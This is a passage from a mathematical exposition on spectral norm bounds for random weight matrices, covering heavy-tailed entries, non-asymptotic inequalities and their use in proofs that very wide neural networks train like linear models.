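The chance that a block contains at least one such entry is at least about 63% of the expected number when that number is at most 1, and at least about 63% otherwise. Since the expected numbers sum to infinity, these chances do too. The blocks have no entries in common, so the events are independent. By the second Borel-Cantelli lemma, independent events whose probabilities sum to infinity occur infinitely often with probability one, so infinitely many blocks almost surely contain such an entry.

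The normalised norm is therefore at least M at infinitely many widths. Since M was arbitrary, the sequence has no upper bound. Cancellation between positive and negative entries cannot prevent this, because the spectral norm is at least as large as the absolute value of any single entry.

### What a single large width requires

An exceptional entry at infinitely many widths can still be improbable at any given one. Silverstein (1989), in *On the weak limit of the largest eigenvalue of a large dimensional...*, found the exact condition for convergence in probability. The largest eigenvalue of S converges in this sense to a fixed number if and only if the entries have mean zero and

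t⁴ · P(|w| ≥ t) → 0 as t grows.

The limit is (1 + √γ)²·E[w²], the usual bulk edge multiplied by the variance.

Silverstein's tail condition comes from the same count of large entries, taken at a single width n. The expected number of entries above M√n is about γn²·P(|w| > M√n). Substituting t = M√n gives γ·t⁴·P(|w| > t)/M⁴, which goes to zero for every M exactly when the tail condition holds. The mean must be zero because, as before, shifting every weight by a fixed amount makes the norm grow like n.

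A finite fourth moment implies the tail condition, t⁴·P(|w| > t) → 0 as t → ∞, but the converse is false. *A necessary and sufficient condition for edge universality at the largest singular...* (Ding and Yang, 2016) gives a distribution that satisfies the condition but has an infinite fourth moment. Its tail is P(|w| > t) = e⁴/(t⁴ log t) for t ≥ e, and a random sign gives it mean zero. Then t⁴·P(|w| > t) = e⁴/log t, which tends to zero.

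For a square matrix with these entries, the chance that some entry exceeds the bulk edge on its own is about 0.39% at width 1,024 and 0.24% at width one million. This chance tends to zero, but very slowly. Each doubling of the width adds new entries, and the chance that one of them exceeds the edge is roughly proportional to 1/k, where k is the number of doublings so far. The sum of 1/k is infinite, so a single infinite table keeps producing entries that exceed the edge, at widths that lie ever further apart.

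Ding and Yang also showed that the largest eigenvalue's fluctuations around the edge have the same limiting distribution as for normal entries if Silverstein's tail condition holds. If it fails, then for every level above the edge, the probability that the largest eigenvalue exceeds that level does not tend to zero as the width grows.

Silverstein's condition is the relevant one for a single network of fixed width, because training doesn't involve an infinite sequence of networks. It differs from a finite fourth moment by little more than a logarithmic factor in the tail, so the distinction matters more for quoting theorems correctly than for choosing a weight distribution.

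### A worked example with power-law entries

Let w have a random sign and satisfy P(|w| > t) = t⁻³ for t ≥ 1. The density of |w| is 3t⁻⁴, so the variance of w is the integral of 3t⁻² from 1 to infinity, which is 3. The fourth moment is the integral of the constant 3 over the same range, which is infinite. Since the variance is finite, the Marchenko-Pastur law holds, and for a square matrix the limiting distribution of the singular values of W/√n has its upper edge at 2√3, about 3.46.

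The expected number of entries above t is n²·t⁻³, which equals 1 at t = n^(2/3), so the largest entry is of order n^(2/3). Dividing by √n gives n^(1/6), which passes the edge, 2√3, at n = 12³ = 1,728. A matrix of that width has about three million weights, and beyond roughly that width a single weight is typically enough to push the norm past the edge.

The norm can pass the edge at a smaller n, because the column that contains the largest entry also has about n ordinary entries. Their squares add up to about 3n, so the column's length divided by √n is about √(n^(1/3) + 3), which reaches the edge, 2√3, at n = 729.

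If the tail is t⁻⁵ instead, the variance is 5/3 and the fourth moment is 5. The largest entry is of order n^(2/5). Dividing it by √n gives n^(−1/10), which becomes negligible as n grows. For a general exponent α, the power of n after this division is 2/α − 1/2, which changes sign at α = 4. The table compares three exponents for square matrices. It gives the typical size of the largest entry, defined as the level that one entry exceeds on average.

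| Tail exponent | Variance | Edge for ‖W‖/√n | Largest entry/√n, width 1,024 | Largest entry/√n, width 16,384 | Chance that one entry exceeds the edge, width 1,024 | Same chance, width 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3.46 | 3.17 | 5.04 | 54% | 95% |
| 4 | 2 | 2.83 | 1 | 1 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 5/3 | 2.58 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.03% | 0.007% |

At exponent 4, the chance stays at 1.6% however wide the matrix is, so the norm does not converge even in probability. At exponent 5, the norm converges with probability one, but the largest entry's share shrinks only as n^(−1/10), so halving it requires a 1,024-fold increase in width.

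For exponents below 4, the largest entry determines the norm almost completely. Heiny and Mikosch describe results in which the largest eigenvalue, divided by the square of the largest entry's typical size, converges to a random variable with a Fréchet distribution, a standard limiting law for maxima. For exponent 3, the probability that ‖W‖ ≤ x·n^(2/3) therefore tends to exp(−x⁻³), and the same limit holds for the largest entry.

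The eigenvalues of W are much less sensitive to large entries than its singular values. Bordenave, Chafaï and García-Zelada (2020) proved that for square matrices the spectral radius, which is the largest absolute value of an eigenvalue, converges in probability to 1 after division by √n, with no condition on the entries' distribution beyond mean zero and variance 1. The norm and spectral radius can differ even for a 2×2 matrix. If the only nonzero entry is t in the top-right corner, the norm is t, but both eigenvalues are zero because applying the matrix twice sends every vector to zero. In the exponent-3 example, the norm divided by √n grows without limit, while the spectral radius divided by √n tends to √3.

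### The smallest singular value needs only a finite variance

The lower end of the spectrum does not need a finite fourth moment, although Bai and Yin assumed one at both ends. Lin, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Phase transition for the smallest eigenvalue of high-dimensional sample correlation matrices*, credit Tikhomirov with showing that, for γ ≠ 1, mean zero and finite variance are enough for the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of S to converge to (1 − √γ)² with probability one. For γ = 1, the lower edge is zero, and the smallest eigenvalue converges to it by the Marchenko-Pastur law alone.

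The difference between the two ends is easiest to see in a layer with more outputs than inputs. Its smallest singular value is the least factor by which it stretches any vector x, and ‖Wx‖² is a sum of squares with one term per row. Deleting rows can only make this sum smaller. If the variance is finite, the number of entries above δ√n is a vanishing fraction of n, so deleting every row that contains one hardly changes the aspect ratio. An isolated large entry can therefore stretch some vectors far too much, but it cannot make the layer shrink another vector much more than usual. (A full proof still has to deal with the moderately large entries that remain.)

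Rescaling the rows can destroy this protection. Lin and colleagues study the sample correlation matrix, which in a weight matrix corresponds to dividing each output unit's weight vector by its length and then taking all the inner products. With more outputs than inputs, finite variance is still enough for the smallest nonzero eigenvalue to reach the lower edge. With fewer outputs than inputs, the result depends on t³·P(|w| > t) as t grows:

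- If it tends to zero, the smallest eigenvalue converges in probability to the lower edge.
- If it tends to infinity, the smallest eigenvalue converges in probability to zero.
- If it tends to a positive constant, the smallest eigenvalue stays random in the limit. It has a positive probability of sitting at the edge and otherwise falls somewhere between zero and the edge.

The third power comes from collisions, in which two rows have a very large entry in the same column. Each of the n columns has about γn entries, so the expected number of same-column pairs with both entries above √n in absolute value is about (γ²/2)·n³·P(|w| > √n)². With t = √n, this equals (γ²/2)·(t³·P(|w| > t))².

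After rescaling, two such rows point in nearly the same or nearly opposite directions, and the layer almost loses one output dimension. Suppose γ = 1/4 and both large entries equal 2√n, with ordinary entries of variance 1. The cosine of the angle between the rows is then 0.8, and the formula of Lin and colleagues gives an eigenvalue near 0.14, below the edge at 0.25. Rescaling shrinks the ordinary entries of both rows, so little is left when a combination of the rows cancels the large entries. Without rescaling, that combination would have a normal length.

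The power-law example with exponent 3 lies exactly at this transition. If the layer has fewer outputs than inputs, the smallest singular value of its weight matrix converges before the rows are rescaled but stays random after rescaling. The largest singular value diverges before rescaling.

### What convergence at the edges adds

The Marchenko-Pastur law gives the limiting average of f(λ) over the eigenvalues λ of S when f is continuous and bounded. Many useful functions, such as λ², log(1 + λ) and 1/λ, are unbounded, so a few stray eigenvalues could distort their averages. The Bai-Yin theorem rules this out because, beyond some width, every nonzero eigenvalue lies within a small distance of the interval between the two edges. Replacing f by a constant outside that range makes it bounded and leaves the average unchanged, so the Marchenko-Pastur law applies.

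Zhu, Zhao and Lu (2026), in *Neural Spectral Capacity*, use this step to score network designs before anyone builds them. Their score for a weight matrix with singular values σᵢ is the sum of ln(1 + σᵢ²), which is twice the information that the matrix could transmit as a noisy linear channel with random normal inputs. Let N and M be the smaller and larger dimensions of the matrix and s² the variance of its entries. As N grows with N/M and Ms² fixed, the score divided by N converges to the average of ln(1 + Ms²λ), where λ follows the Marchenko-Pastur law with ratio N/M.

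The logarithm is unbounded, so the proof uses convergence at the edges to confine the eigenvalues to a fixed interval. The formula depends only on the shape of the matrix and the variance of its entries. Zhu and colleagues report that its error relative to direct computation is below 0.4% when the smaller dimension is 128, and about 0.01% when it is 1,024. Because a design's total score is the sum of its matrices' scores, an exact search can find the highest-scoring design under a parameter budget.

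The fourth-moment condition is stronger than necessary for this function. The average eigenvalue equals the average squared entry, so finite variance is enough for it to converge. A logarithm grows more slowly than λ, so eigenvalues above a high threshold contribute little to the logarithm's average. They can contribute more to the averages of faster-growing functions. In the exponent-3 example, the largest eigenvalue of S is of order n^(1/3), so it adds about n^(p/3 − 1) to the average of λᵖ. This vanishes for p = 2 but grows without limit for p = 4.

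Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the early signatures of feature learning in deep linear networks*, need both edges of the Marchenko-Pastur distribution. They take a network without the nonlinear function φ, train it for one step of gradient descent, and fit a ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients) to the features in a hidden layer. They then compute the error on new data as the numbers of examples and input dimensions grow together.

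The random matrix in this calculation is built from the training data, with normal entries, and plays the same role as W. With no ridge penalty, the error involves averages of 1/λ over the eigenvalues λ, and a single eigenvalue near zero could dominate them. The simulations use 1,000 examples in 5,000 dimensions, a ratio of 0.2, so the Marchenko-Pastur law has edges at about 0.31 and 2.09. Because the smallest eigenvalue converges to the lower edge, the eigenvalues stay away from zero, and the average of 1/λ tends to 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25.

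Almost-sure convergence is not enough to control expected values over random draws, because rare draws at each width could have eigenvalues so large that they dominate the mean. Bhandarkar and Hanin rule this out with an inequality for finite matrices with normally distributed entries, by which the probability of a norm well above the edge falls exponentially with the dimension.

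## How large is the norm at a real, finite width?

The Bai-Yin theorem gives only a limit, with no estimate of the probability that the normalised norm of a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix exceeds, say, 2.1. A proof about a network of width 1,024 needs that estimate, and if the network has 50 such matrices, the bound on the norm must hold for all 50 at once.

Rudelson (2013), in *Recent developments in non-asymptotic theory of random matrices*, compares this problem with averaging independent random variables. The law of large numbers guarantees that the average converges to its expected value, but bounding the error for a given number of variables requires a result such as Hoeffding's inequality.

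How wide a matrix must be for its norm to be close to the limit depends on the distribution of its entries. Seginer (2000), in *The Expected Norm of Random Matrices*, gives an n×n example whose entries are +1 or −1 with probability 1/(2n) each, and otherwise zero. Its spectral norm grows without limit instead of approaching 2, the usual limit for entries with variance 1/n. The norm is at least the length of the longest row, and a row's squared length is its number of nonzero entries. That number varies from row to row, and the length of the longest row grows roughly like √(log n / log log n). The Bai-Yin theorem doesn't apply because the distribution changes with n. It does apply if the share of nonzero entries stays fixed, but the smaller that share, the wider the matrix has to be before its norm is close to the limit.

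A non-asymptotic bound avoids the problem by giving an inequality, with a probability attached, at every width.

### Gordon's theorem for normal entries

Let W be an m × n matrix of independent standard normal entries. By Gordon's theorem, the expected value of ‖W‖ is at most √m + √n for every m and n, with no error term. Vershynin proves this by comparing two families of random variables.

The spectral norm is the maximum of vᵀWu over unit vectors u (with n coordinates) and v (with m). Each vᵀWu is a standard normal variable, but different pairs (u, v) give correlated values, so their maximum is hard to compute directly. The proof compares them with the simpler variables g·u + h·v, where g and h are independent vectors of n and m standard normal coordinates. The maximum of these is ‖g‖ + ‖h‖, reached when u points along g and v along h. Its expected value is at most √n + √m, because ‖g‖²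 and ‖h‖² have means n and m.

Slepian's inequality connects the two families. Suppose that, for any two pairs (u, v) and (u′, v′), the mean squared difference between the variables in the first family is no larger than in the second. Then the expected maximum of the first family is no larger either. With a = u·u′ and b = v·v′, the mean squared differences are

2 − 2ab for vᵀWu, and 4 − 2a − 2b for g·u + h·v.

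The second exceeds the first by 2(1 − a)(1 − b), which is never negative because the inner product of two unit vectors is at most 1.

### From the average to a single draw

Gordon's theorem bounds only the average norm, so bounding the norm of a single draw takes a further step. Adding a matrix D to W changes the spectral norm by at most ‖D‖, which is at most the Frobenius norm of D, the Euclidean distance the entries move. The spectral norm is therefore a 1-Lipschitz function of the entries. Any such function of independent standard normal variables exceeds its mean by more than t with probability at most exp(−t²/2), however many variables there are.

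Together with Gordon's theorem, this gives

‖W‖ ≤ √m + √n + t, except with probability at most 2exp(−t²/2).

The factor of 2 appears because the usual statement also bounds the smallest singular value from below. The upper bound alone holds without it.

For m = n = 1,024 and t = 5, the bound is 32 + 32 + 5 = 69. Dividing by 32 gives a normalised norm of at most about 2.16, except with probability about 7 in a million.

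The allowance t need not grow with the width, so its effect on the normalised norm shrinks like 1/√n. If the tolerance is fixed at 0.1 above the limit of 2, then t = 0.1√n and the failure probability is at most 2exp(−n/200), which is 1.2% at width 1,024 and less than 3 in a billion at width 4,096. For any fixed positive tolerance, the sum of these probabilities over all widths is finite. The upper half of the limit theorem for normal entries then follows by the Borel-Cantelli lemma, even if a new matrix is drawn at every width.

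### How close the norm is to its limit

At width 1,024 the norm is normally much closer to 64 than the allowance of 5 suggests. Brailovskaya and van Handel (2024), in *Extremal random matrices with independent entries and matrix superconcentration inequalities*, quote the classical limit for normal entries. As m and n grow in proportion, ‖W‖ behaves like

√m + √n + ½(1/√m + 1/√n)^(1/3) · s,

where s follows the Tracy-Widom distribution, which has a mean of about −1.21 and a standard deviation of about 1.27. For m = n = 1,024 the factor in front of s is about 0.198, or 0.006 after division by 32. The normalised norm of such a matrix is therefore typically about 1.993, give or take 0.008.

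For square matrices, this scale is 0.63·n^(−2/3) in normalised units. It is about 0.025 at width 128, 0.006 at width 1,024 and below 0.002 at width 8,192. The limit is therefore an accurate estimate for normally distributed weights at the widths of ordinary networks.

The Lipschitz argument allows for fluctuations of order 1 in ‖W‖, or about 0.03 in the normalised norm at width 1,024. The bound cannot be smaller because it covers every 1-Lipschitz function, including the value of a single entry, which itself fluctuates by order 1. Brailovskaya and van Handel associate the norm's much smaller fluctuations with the many singular values that lie close to the largest one. If the entries of one row have a large enough variance, a single singular value separates from the rest and fluctuates by the same order as one entry.

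For very large t, the rate exp(−t²/2) is correct. Rudelson and Vershynin explain that when a square matrix has a norm far above its mean, the most likely cause is one enormous entry, and a normal entry has this kind of tail. Smaller excesses involve many entries at once. For that range, Brailovskaya and van Handel prove that, at finite width, the probability of the norm exceeding √m + √n by t·min(m, n)^(−1/6) is at most exp(−Ct^(3/2))/C. The constant C is unspecified, so Gordon's theorem is still better for getting a numerical bound at width 1,024.

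### Uniform weights and random signs

Gordon's theorem doesn't cover uniform weights. Brailovskaya and van Handel also treat independent entries with symmetric distributions whose even moments are no larger than those of a standard normal variable. Random signs qualify, and so do uniform entries of variance 1. For these matrices,

‖W‖ ≤ √m + √n + 1 + t, except with probability at most 2·min(m, n)·exp(−t²/2).

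At width 1,024, a failure probability of 7 in a million now requires t ≈ 6.2, and the bound on the normalised norm rises from 2.16 to 2.23.

An earlier bound shows that the right limit doesn't guarantee a good number at finite width. Bandeira and van Handel (2016), in *Sharp nonasymptotic bounds on the norm of random matrices with independent entries*, bound the expected norm of the same matrices by

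(1 + ε)(√m + √n + 5√(log min(m, n)) / √(log(1 + ε))),

for any ε between 0 and ½. As a square matrix widens, ε can shrink to zero slowly and the bound on the normalised norm tends to 2. At width 1,024, however, the best choice of ε still gives only about 3.55.

### The net argument for sub-Gaussian entries

A random variable w is sub-Gaussian if its tails are no heavier than those of some normal variable, meaning that P(|w| > t) ≤ 2exp(−t²/K²) for some constant K and every t > 0. Every bounded random variable is sub-Gaussian. If the entries of a weight matrix are independent and sub-Gaussian with mean zero, a short argument bounds its spectral norm up to a constant factor.

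For fixed unit vectors u and v, vᵀWu is a linear combination of the independent entries of W, with coefficients whose squares add up to 1. Such a sum is also sub-Gaussian, so the probability that it exceeds s is at most 2exp(−cs²), where c depends on K. This bound applies to one fixed pair of vectors, but the norm is the maximum of vᵀWu over infinitely many pairs.

The remedy is a net, a finite set of unit vectors such that every unit vector lies within ½ of one of them. We can build one by adding unit vectors that are at least ½ away from all the earlier ones until no more fit. Balls of radius ¼ around these vectors don't overlap, and they all lie inside a ball of radius 5/4. Comparing volumes shows that in n dimensions the net has at most 5ⁿ vectors.

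Let u be the vector that W stretches most, and let u′ be a net vector within ½ of it. Then ‖Wu′‖ ≥ ‖W‖ − ½‖W‖, so ‖W‖ is at most twice the largest stretch on the net. Using a second net for v costs another factor of 2. There are at most 5^(m+n) pairs of net vectors, and adding up their failure probabilities gives

P(‖W‖ > 4s) ≤ 5^(m+n) · 2exp(−cs²).

The right-hand side is small once s is a large enough multiple of √m + √n. After a change of constants, ‖W‖ ≤ C(√m + √n + t) with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−t²), where C depends only on K.

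For random signs, c = ½, and at width 1,024 the argument bounds the normalised norm by 10.2 at the failure probability used above, compared with 2.23 from the sharper theorem. A finer net reduces the factor of 4 but contains more vectors, and the best compromise gives a bound of about 4.3. The argument can't reach 2 because it adds up the failure probabilities of all pairs as if the failures never overlapped, although W maps neighbouring vectors to nearly the same output.

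The loss of the leading constant 1 comes from the method. Rudelson and Vershynin describe a theorem of Feldheim and Sodin that restores it for sub-Gaussian entries of variance 1, with m ≥ n. The probability that ‖W‖ exceeds √m + √n + τ√m is at most C·exp(−cnτ^(3/2)), but the constants C and c are unspecified. For layers with far more outputs than inputs, Vershynin's *Some problems in asymptotic convex geometry and random matrices* gives the bound √m + C√n, in which the unknown constant multiplies only the smaller term.

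A proof can leave C unspecified if it only needs ‖W‖ to be of order √n, as many proofs that wide networks train like linear models do. The value of C matters if the argument requires the norm to be below a particular number.

### Latała's inequality for a finite fourth moment

Heavier tails rule out the net argument, because the failure probability of each pair no longer falls fast enough to outweigh 5^(m+n) pairs. Latała (2005), in *Some estimates of norms of random matrices*, proved that for any independent entries with mean zero, the expected norm is at most a universal constant C times the sum of three terms:

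- the largest value, over the rows, of √(Σⱼ E[wᵢⱼ²]);
- the largest value, over the columns, of √(Σᵢ E[wᵢⱼ²]);
- the fourth root of the sum of E[wᵢⱼ⁴] over all entries.

If every entry has variance 1 and fourth moment κ, the terms are √n, √m and (κmn)^(1/4). For a square matrix they add up to (2 + κ^(1/4))√n, so the expected norm is of order √n. The third term accounts for isolated large entries, since the largest entry is at most the fourth root of the sum of the entries' fourth powers.

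The third term can make this bound too loose. In Seginer's sparse example, it is n^(1/4), which grows much faster than the norm. Seginer proved a more precise result for independent, identically distributed entries with mean zero. The expected norm is at most a constant times the sum of the expected lengths of the longest row and the longest column, and at least as large as either expected length. The constant does not depend on the shape of the matrix or the distribution of its entries.

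Latała's inequality bounds only the average norm. By Markov's inequality, the norm of a single draw exceeds M times that bound with probability at most 1/M, so reducing the failure probability to 1% this way requires a bound 100 times larger. Sharper estimates are possible for particular distributions, but a finite fourth moment isn't enough to guarantee an exponentially small failure probability. In the earlier example with tail t⁻⁵, the probability that at least one entry exceeds a fixed multiple of √n falls only like 1/√n.

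The last column of the table gives the bound on the normalised norm of a square layer of width 1,024 at a failure probability of 7 in a million.

| Entries (independent, mean 0, variance 1) | Bound on ‖W‖ | Failure probability | Width 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | √m + √n + t | 2exp(−t²/2) | 2.16 |
| Symmetric, even moments at most normal | √m + √n + 1 + t | 2·min(m, n)·exp(−t²/2) | 2.23 |
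| Sub-Gaussian | C(√m + √n + t), C depends on the tails | 2exp(−t²) | about 4.3 for random signs |
| Fourth moment κ | MC(√m + √n + (κmn)^(1/4)), C universal | 1/M | no explicit number |

### All layers at once

A proof needs a separate bound for each weight matrix but not for each training example, because a bound on ‖W‖ covers every input. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of L matrices exceeds its bound is at most the sum of their failure probabilities, whether or not the matrices are independent.

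For L square layers with normal entries, all the norms are at most 2√n + t except with probability at most 2L·exp(−t²/2). With 100 layers of width 1,024 and t = 5, that is less than 1 in 1,000. To keep every normalised norm below 2 + ε with a total failure probability of at most δ, it is enough that

n ≥ (2/ε²) · log(2L/δ),

where log is the natural logarithm. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 1%, the formula requires a width of about 1,060 for one layer, 1,980 for 100 layers and 2,900 for 10,000 layers. At width 4,096 it allows almost four million layers.

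The logarithm appears because each layer's failure probability is exponentially small. With the tail t⁻⁵, the chance that some layer contains an entry above a fixed multiple of √n is roughly proportional to L/√n, so the width must grow like L². The bulk edge for this tail is at 2.58, and the same tolerance and failure probability require a width of at least about 5,200 for 100 layers and more than 50 million for 10,000 layers.

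## How does the bound help prove that very wide networks train like linear models?

A network's output is usually a complicated function of its weights, but in a very wide network with suitably scaled weights, it is almost linear in the weights throughout the region that gradient descent visits. The standard proofs of this begin by bounding the spectral norm of each random weight matrix.

Let θ be the list of all the trainable numbers in a network, θ₀ its value at initialisation, and f(θ) the outputs on the training examples. The Jacobian J(θ) is the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every parameter. The linearised network replaces f by its tangent at θ₀:

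f_lin(θ) = f(θ₀) + J(θ₀)(θ − θ₀).

This function is linear in the parameters, but usually not in the inputs.

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) of two inputs is the inner product of the output's gradients with respect to the parameters at those inputs. Over the training set, these inner products form the matrix JJᵀ, where the rows of J are the gradients. If g is the vector of errors and the loss is half the sum of their squares, a small gradient step with learning rate η changes g by about −ηJJᵀg. If the kernel stays constant, the errors shrink at rates set by its eigenvalues, and the initial network determines the whole course of training.

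Jacot and colleagues showed in 2018 that the kernel becomes constant when the hidden layers grow to infinite width one after another. In *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) let all the hidden layers widen together. They fix the number of hidden layers L, give the hidden weights variance σ²/n, and use a learning rate of η₀/n. The relevant kernel is then JJᵀ/n. They assume that the smallest eigenvalue λ of its infinite-width limit is positive, and that the slope of φ is bounded and changes at a bounded rate, which excludes the ReLU.

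If η₀ is small enough, then with probability close to 1 at large widths, the training error falls to zero geometrically, while the distance ‖θ − θ₀‖, the change in the kernel, and the difference between the network's output and the linearised network's output all stay of order 1/√n throughout training. With σ = 1, the Frobenius norm of a hidden weight matrix is about √n, so training changes the matrix by a fraction of order 1/n. The output can still change by an amount that does not shrink with width, because the Jacobian's norm is of order √n.

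### The lemma, line by line

Most of the work is in a lemma about the ball of radius C/√n around θ₀. It states that, for some constant K that does not depend on C, any two points θ and θ̃ in the ball satisfy

‖J(θ)‖ ≤ K√n and ‖J(θ) − J(θ̃)‖ ≤ K√n·‖θ − θ̃‖,

where the norms of J are Frobenius norms. The second inequality is a Lipschitz condition: the Jacobian can change only in proportion to the distance moved.

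To keep the formulas short, we assume that σ = 1, that there are no biases, and that the activation φ has φ(0) = 0 and a slope of at most 1. Layer l computes hₗ = Wₗxₗ₋₁ and xₗ = φ(hₗ), and δₗ is the gradient of one output with respect to hₗ.

The proof starts by bounding the spectral norms of the weight matrices at initialisation. By the inequality for normal entries, each matrix between hidden layers has a norm only slightly above 2. For the first matrix, which has n₀ inputs and entries of variance 1/n₀, Lee and colleagues use the bound 3√(n/n₀).

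The triangle inequality extends these bounds to the whole ball. Moving the parameters by at most C/√n changes each matrix's spectral norm by at most C/√n. At width 1,024 with C = 10, this adds at most 0.31 to the initial bound of 2.16, so the norm stays below 3, the value Lee and colleagues use.

The norm bound limits how much the activations can grow at each layer. Since φ has slope at most 1, ‖xₗ‖ ≤ ‖Wₗ‖·‖xₗ₋₁‖ ≤ 3‖xₗ₋₁‖. The first hidden layer's activations have length of order √n, so those of every later layer do too.

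The gradients travel backward through the same matrices. By the chain rule, δₗ = DₗWₗ₊₁ᵀδₗ₊₁, where Dₗ is the diagonal matrix of slopes φ′(hₗ). Wₗ₊₁ᵀ has the same spectral norm as Wₗ₊₁, so ‖δₗ‖ ≤ 3‖δₗ₊₁‖. Applying the norm bound again at each layer shows that every δₗ has length of order 1.

These two estimates bound the Jacobian. The gradient of the output with respect to Wₗ is δₗxₗ₋₁ᵀ. Its Frobenius norm is ‖δₗ‖·‖xₗ₋₁‖, which is of order √n. Summing the squares over layers and training examples gives the first inequality.

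For the second inequality, the proof compares two networks in the ball. The difference between their values of hₗ splits into two parts:

hₗ − h̃ₗ = Wₗ(xₗ₋₁ − x̃ₗ₋₁) + (Wₗ − W̃ₗ)x̃ₗ₋₁.

The norm bound controls the first part, and the second part is at most ‖θ − θ̃‖ times a length of order √n. Applying this layer by layer, from input to output, shows that the activations of the two networks differ by at most order √n·‖θ − θ̃‖.

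Comparing the gradients is harder because both the matrices and the slopes in Dₗ change. The change in each unit's slope is multiplied by that unit's coordinate of Wₗ₊₁ᵀδₗ₊₁. The norm bound limits the length of this vector to order 1, but a single coordinate could still be of order 1, which would make the estimate too large by a factor of √n. The proof therefore also needs every coordinate to be of order 1/√n.

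Lee and colleagues call this estimate "not difficult" and treat K as independent of n. With normal weights and at least two hidden layers, the second inequality needs an extra factor of order √(log n). In the last hidden layer the coordinates are the output weights, and the largest of n normal weights is larger than a typical one by about that factor. Changing only the weights that feed the unit with the largest output weight attains the extra factor. This factor slightly slows the convergence but doesn't change the conclusion.

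### From the lemma to training

One gradient step moves the parameters by at most (η₀/n)·‖J‖·‖g‖ ≤ η₀K‖g‖/√n. As long as the parameters stay in the ball, the kernel stays close to its limit, and each step multiplies ‖g‖ by at most 1 − η₀λ/3. The step lengths are therefore bounded by a geometric series. If the initial error is at most R₀, they add up to at most 3KR₀/(λ√n).

Choosing C = 3KR₀/λ makes the ball large enough to contain the whole path. This choice is valid because K was fixed before C. The lemma then bounds the change in the kernel by 2K²‖θ − θ₀‖, which is at most 6K³R₀/(λ√n). Grönwall's inequality, which limits how far the solutions of two similar differential equations can drift apart, turns this into a bound on the difference between the network and its linearisation.

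In experiments, the kernel changed less than the theorem's upper bound. Lee and colleagues trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers on 128 images of handwritten digits for 131,072 steps. As the networks widened, the relative change in the hidden weights fell in proportion to 1/n, and the change in the kernel fell at a rate closer to 1/n than 1/√n. They also trained a residual network with 1,024 channels on all 50,000 images of the CIFAR-10 training set, and its outputs closely followed those of its linearised version.

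The agreement got worse with more training data at a fixed width. It could also fail late in training with the cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classification, because some outputs keep growing instead of settling at a target.

### Why the second derivatives vanish

In *On the linearity of large non-linear models*, Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020) reach the same conclusion through the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of one output with respect to all the parameters. They use the NTK parametrisation, in which the trainable parameters are √n times larger, so the ball has a fixed radius R instead of C/√n.

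The norm ‖H‖ limits how fast the gradient can change, so if ‖H‖ ≤ ε throughout the ball, the gradient changes by at most εR. The kernel is an inner product of two gradients, so it changes by at most εR times the sum of their lengths, which are of order 1. The kernel therefore becomes constant if ε tends to zero.

The simplest case has one hidden layer, a single number x as input and fixed output weights vᵢ = ±1:

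f = (1/√n) Σ vᵢφ(wᵢx).

Each weight wᵢ affects only its own unit, so H is diagonal, with entries vᵢφ″(wᵢx)x²/√n. Its spectral norm is its largest entry in absolute value, which is of order 1/√n, so this case needs no random matrix theory. The squared length of the gradient is the average of x²φ′(wᵢx)² over the n units, which does not shrink as n grows. *Transition to Linearity of Wide Neural Networks Is an Emerging Property* (Liu, Zhu and Belkin, 2022) extends this result to any sum of n smooth models with separate parameters and weights ±1, divided by √n. The quadratic term in the Taylor expansion is then at most βR²/(2√n), where β bounds each model's second derivatives.

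In a deeper network, a weight affects every unit in the layers above it, so the proof needs a bound on the spectral norm. By the chain rule, each block of H is a sum of products, and most of the factors are derivatives of one layer with respect to the previous one. The norms of these derivatives are at most ‖W‖/√n. Since ‖W‖ ≤ 3√n at initialisation, they are at most 3 + R/√n anywhere in the ball.

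The remaining factors combine the second derivatives of one layer with the vector b, the gradient of the output with respect to that layer's activations. For unit vectors u and v, a typical term is

(1/n) Σ bᵢφ″(hᵢ)(Wu)ᵢ(Wv)ᵢ ≤ β · max|bᵢ| · ‖W‖²/n,

where β now bounds |φ″|. Since ‖W‖² is of order n, the right-hand side is of the same order as the largest coordinate of b. If the proof used the Frobenius norm instead of the spectral norm, ‖W‖² would become n² and the bound would be n times larger.

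The vector b has n coordinates and a length of order 1. Liu and colleagues use the tails of the normal distribution to show that its largest coordinate at initialisation is of order 1/√n, up to logarithms. The norm bound then shows that b moves by no more than about 1/√n anywhere in the ball. The Hessian depends on the largest coordinate of b, so it is also of order 1/√n, up to logarithms. The gradient depends on the length of b and stays of order 1.

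This explanation differs from the common one that the kernel stays constant because the weights barely move. Liu and colleagues point out that the whole parameter vector can move a fixed distance even if each weight moves very little. The distance to a solution is at least the initial error divided by the largest gradient length, and in the NTK parametrisation neither of these shrinks with width.

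Two counterexamples support the point. Applying a non-linear function to a wide network's output can leave the path of the parameters exactly the same, but the kernel changes by a fixed amount because the slope of the function changes. In experiments with 60 data points and widths from 30 to a million, the kernel of a network with a linear output approached a constant. With a softmax output, which turns the outputs into probabilities, the kernel changed substantially at every width.

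The other counterexample is a bottleneck, a narrow layer between wide ones. The layer after a one-unit bottleneck has only one input, and the scaling divides by the number of inputs, so the factor ‖W‖²/n in the bound above becomes ‖W‖², which grows like n. Liu and colleagues proved for one such network that the Hessian does not vanish. In networks of width 10,000 with a bottleneck of 3 to 1,000 units, they found that the relative change in the kernel fell roughly like one over the square root of the bottleneck's width.

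### What a finite fourth moment can replace

Both proofs assume normally distributed initial weights. The table shows what happens to each step if the weights are only independent and identically distributed, with mean zero and a finite fourth moment.

| Step | Role of the norm bound | With only a finite fourth moment |
|---|---|---|
| Initial matrices between hidden layers | It is the step | Holds with probability tending to 1, by the Bai-Yin theorem |
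| First and last matrices | Simpler version, since one side has fixed size | Holds even with only finite variance |
| Extension to the ball | Starting point | Unchanged |
| Lengths of activations and gradients | Once per layer | Unchanged |
| Largest gradient coordinate | Controls its movement in the ball | Initial size grows from about √(log n)/√n to as much as n^(−1/4) |
| Probability of failure | Exponentially small | No exponential bound |

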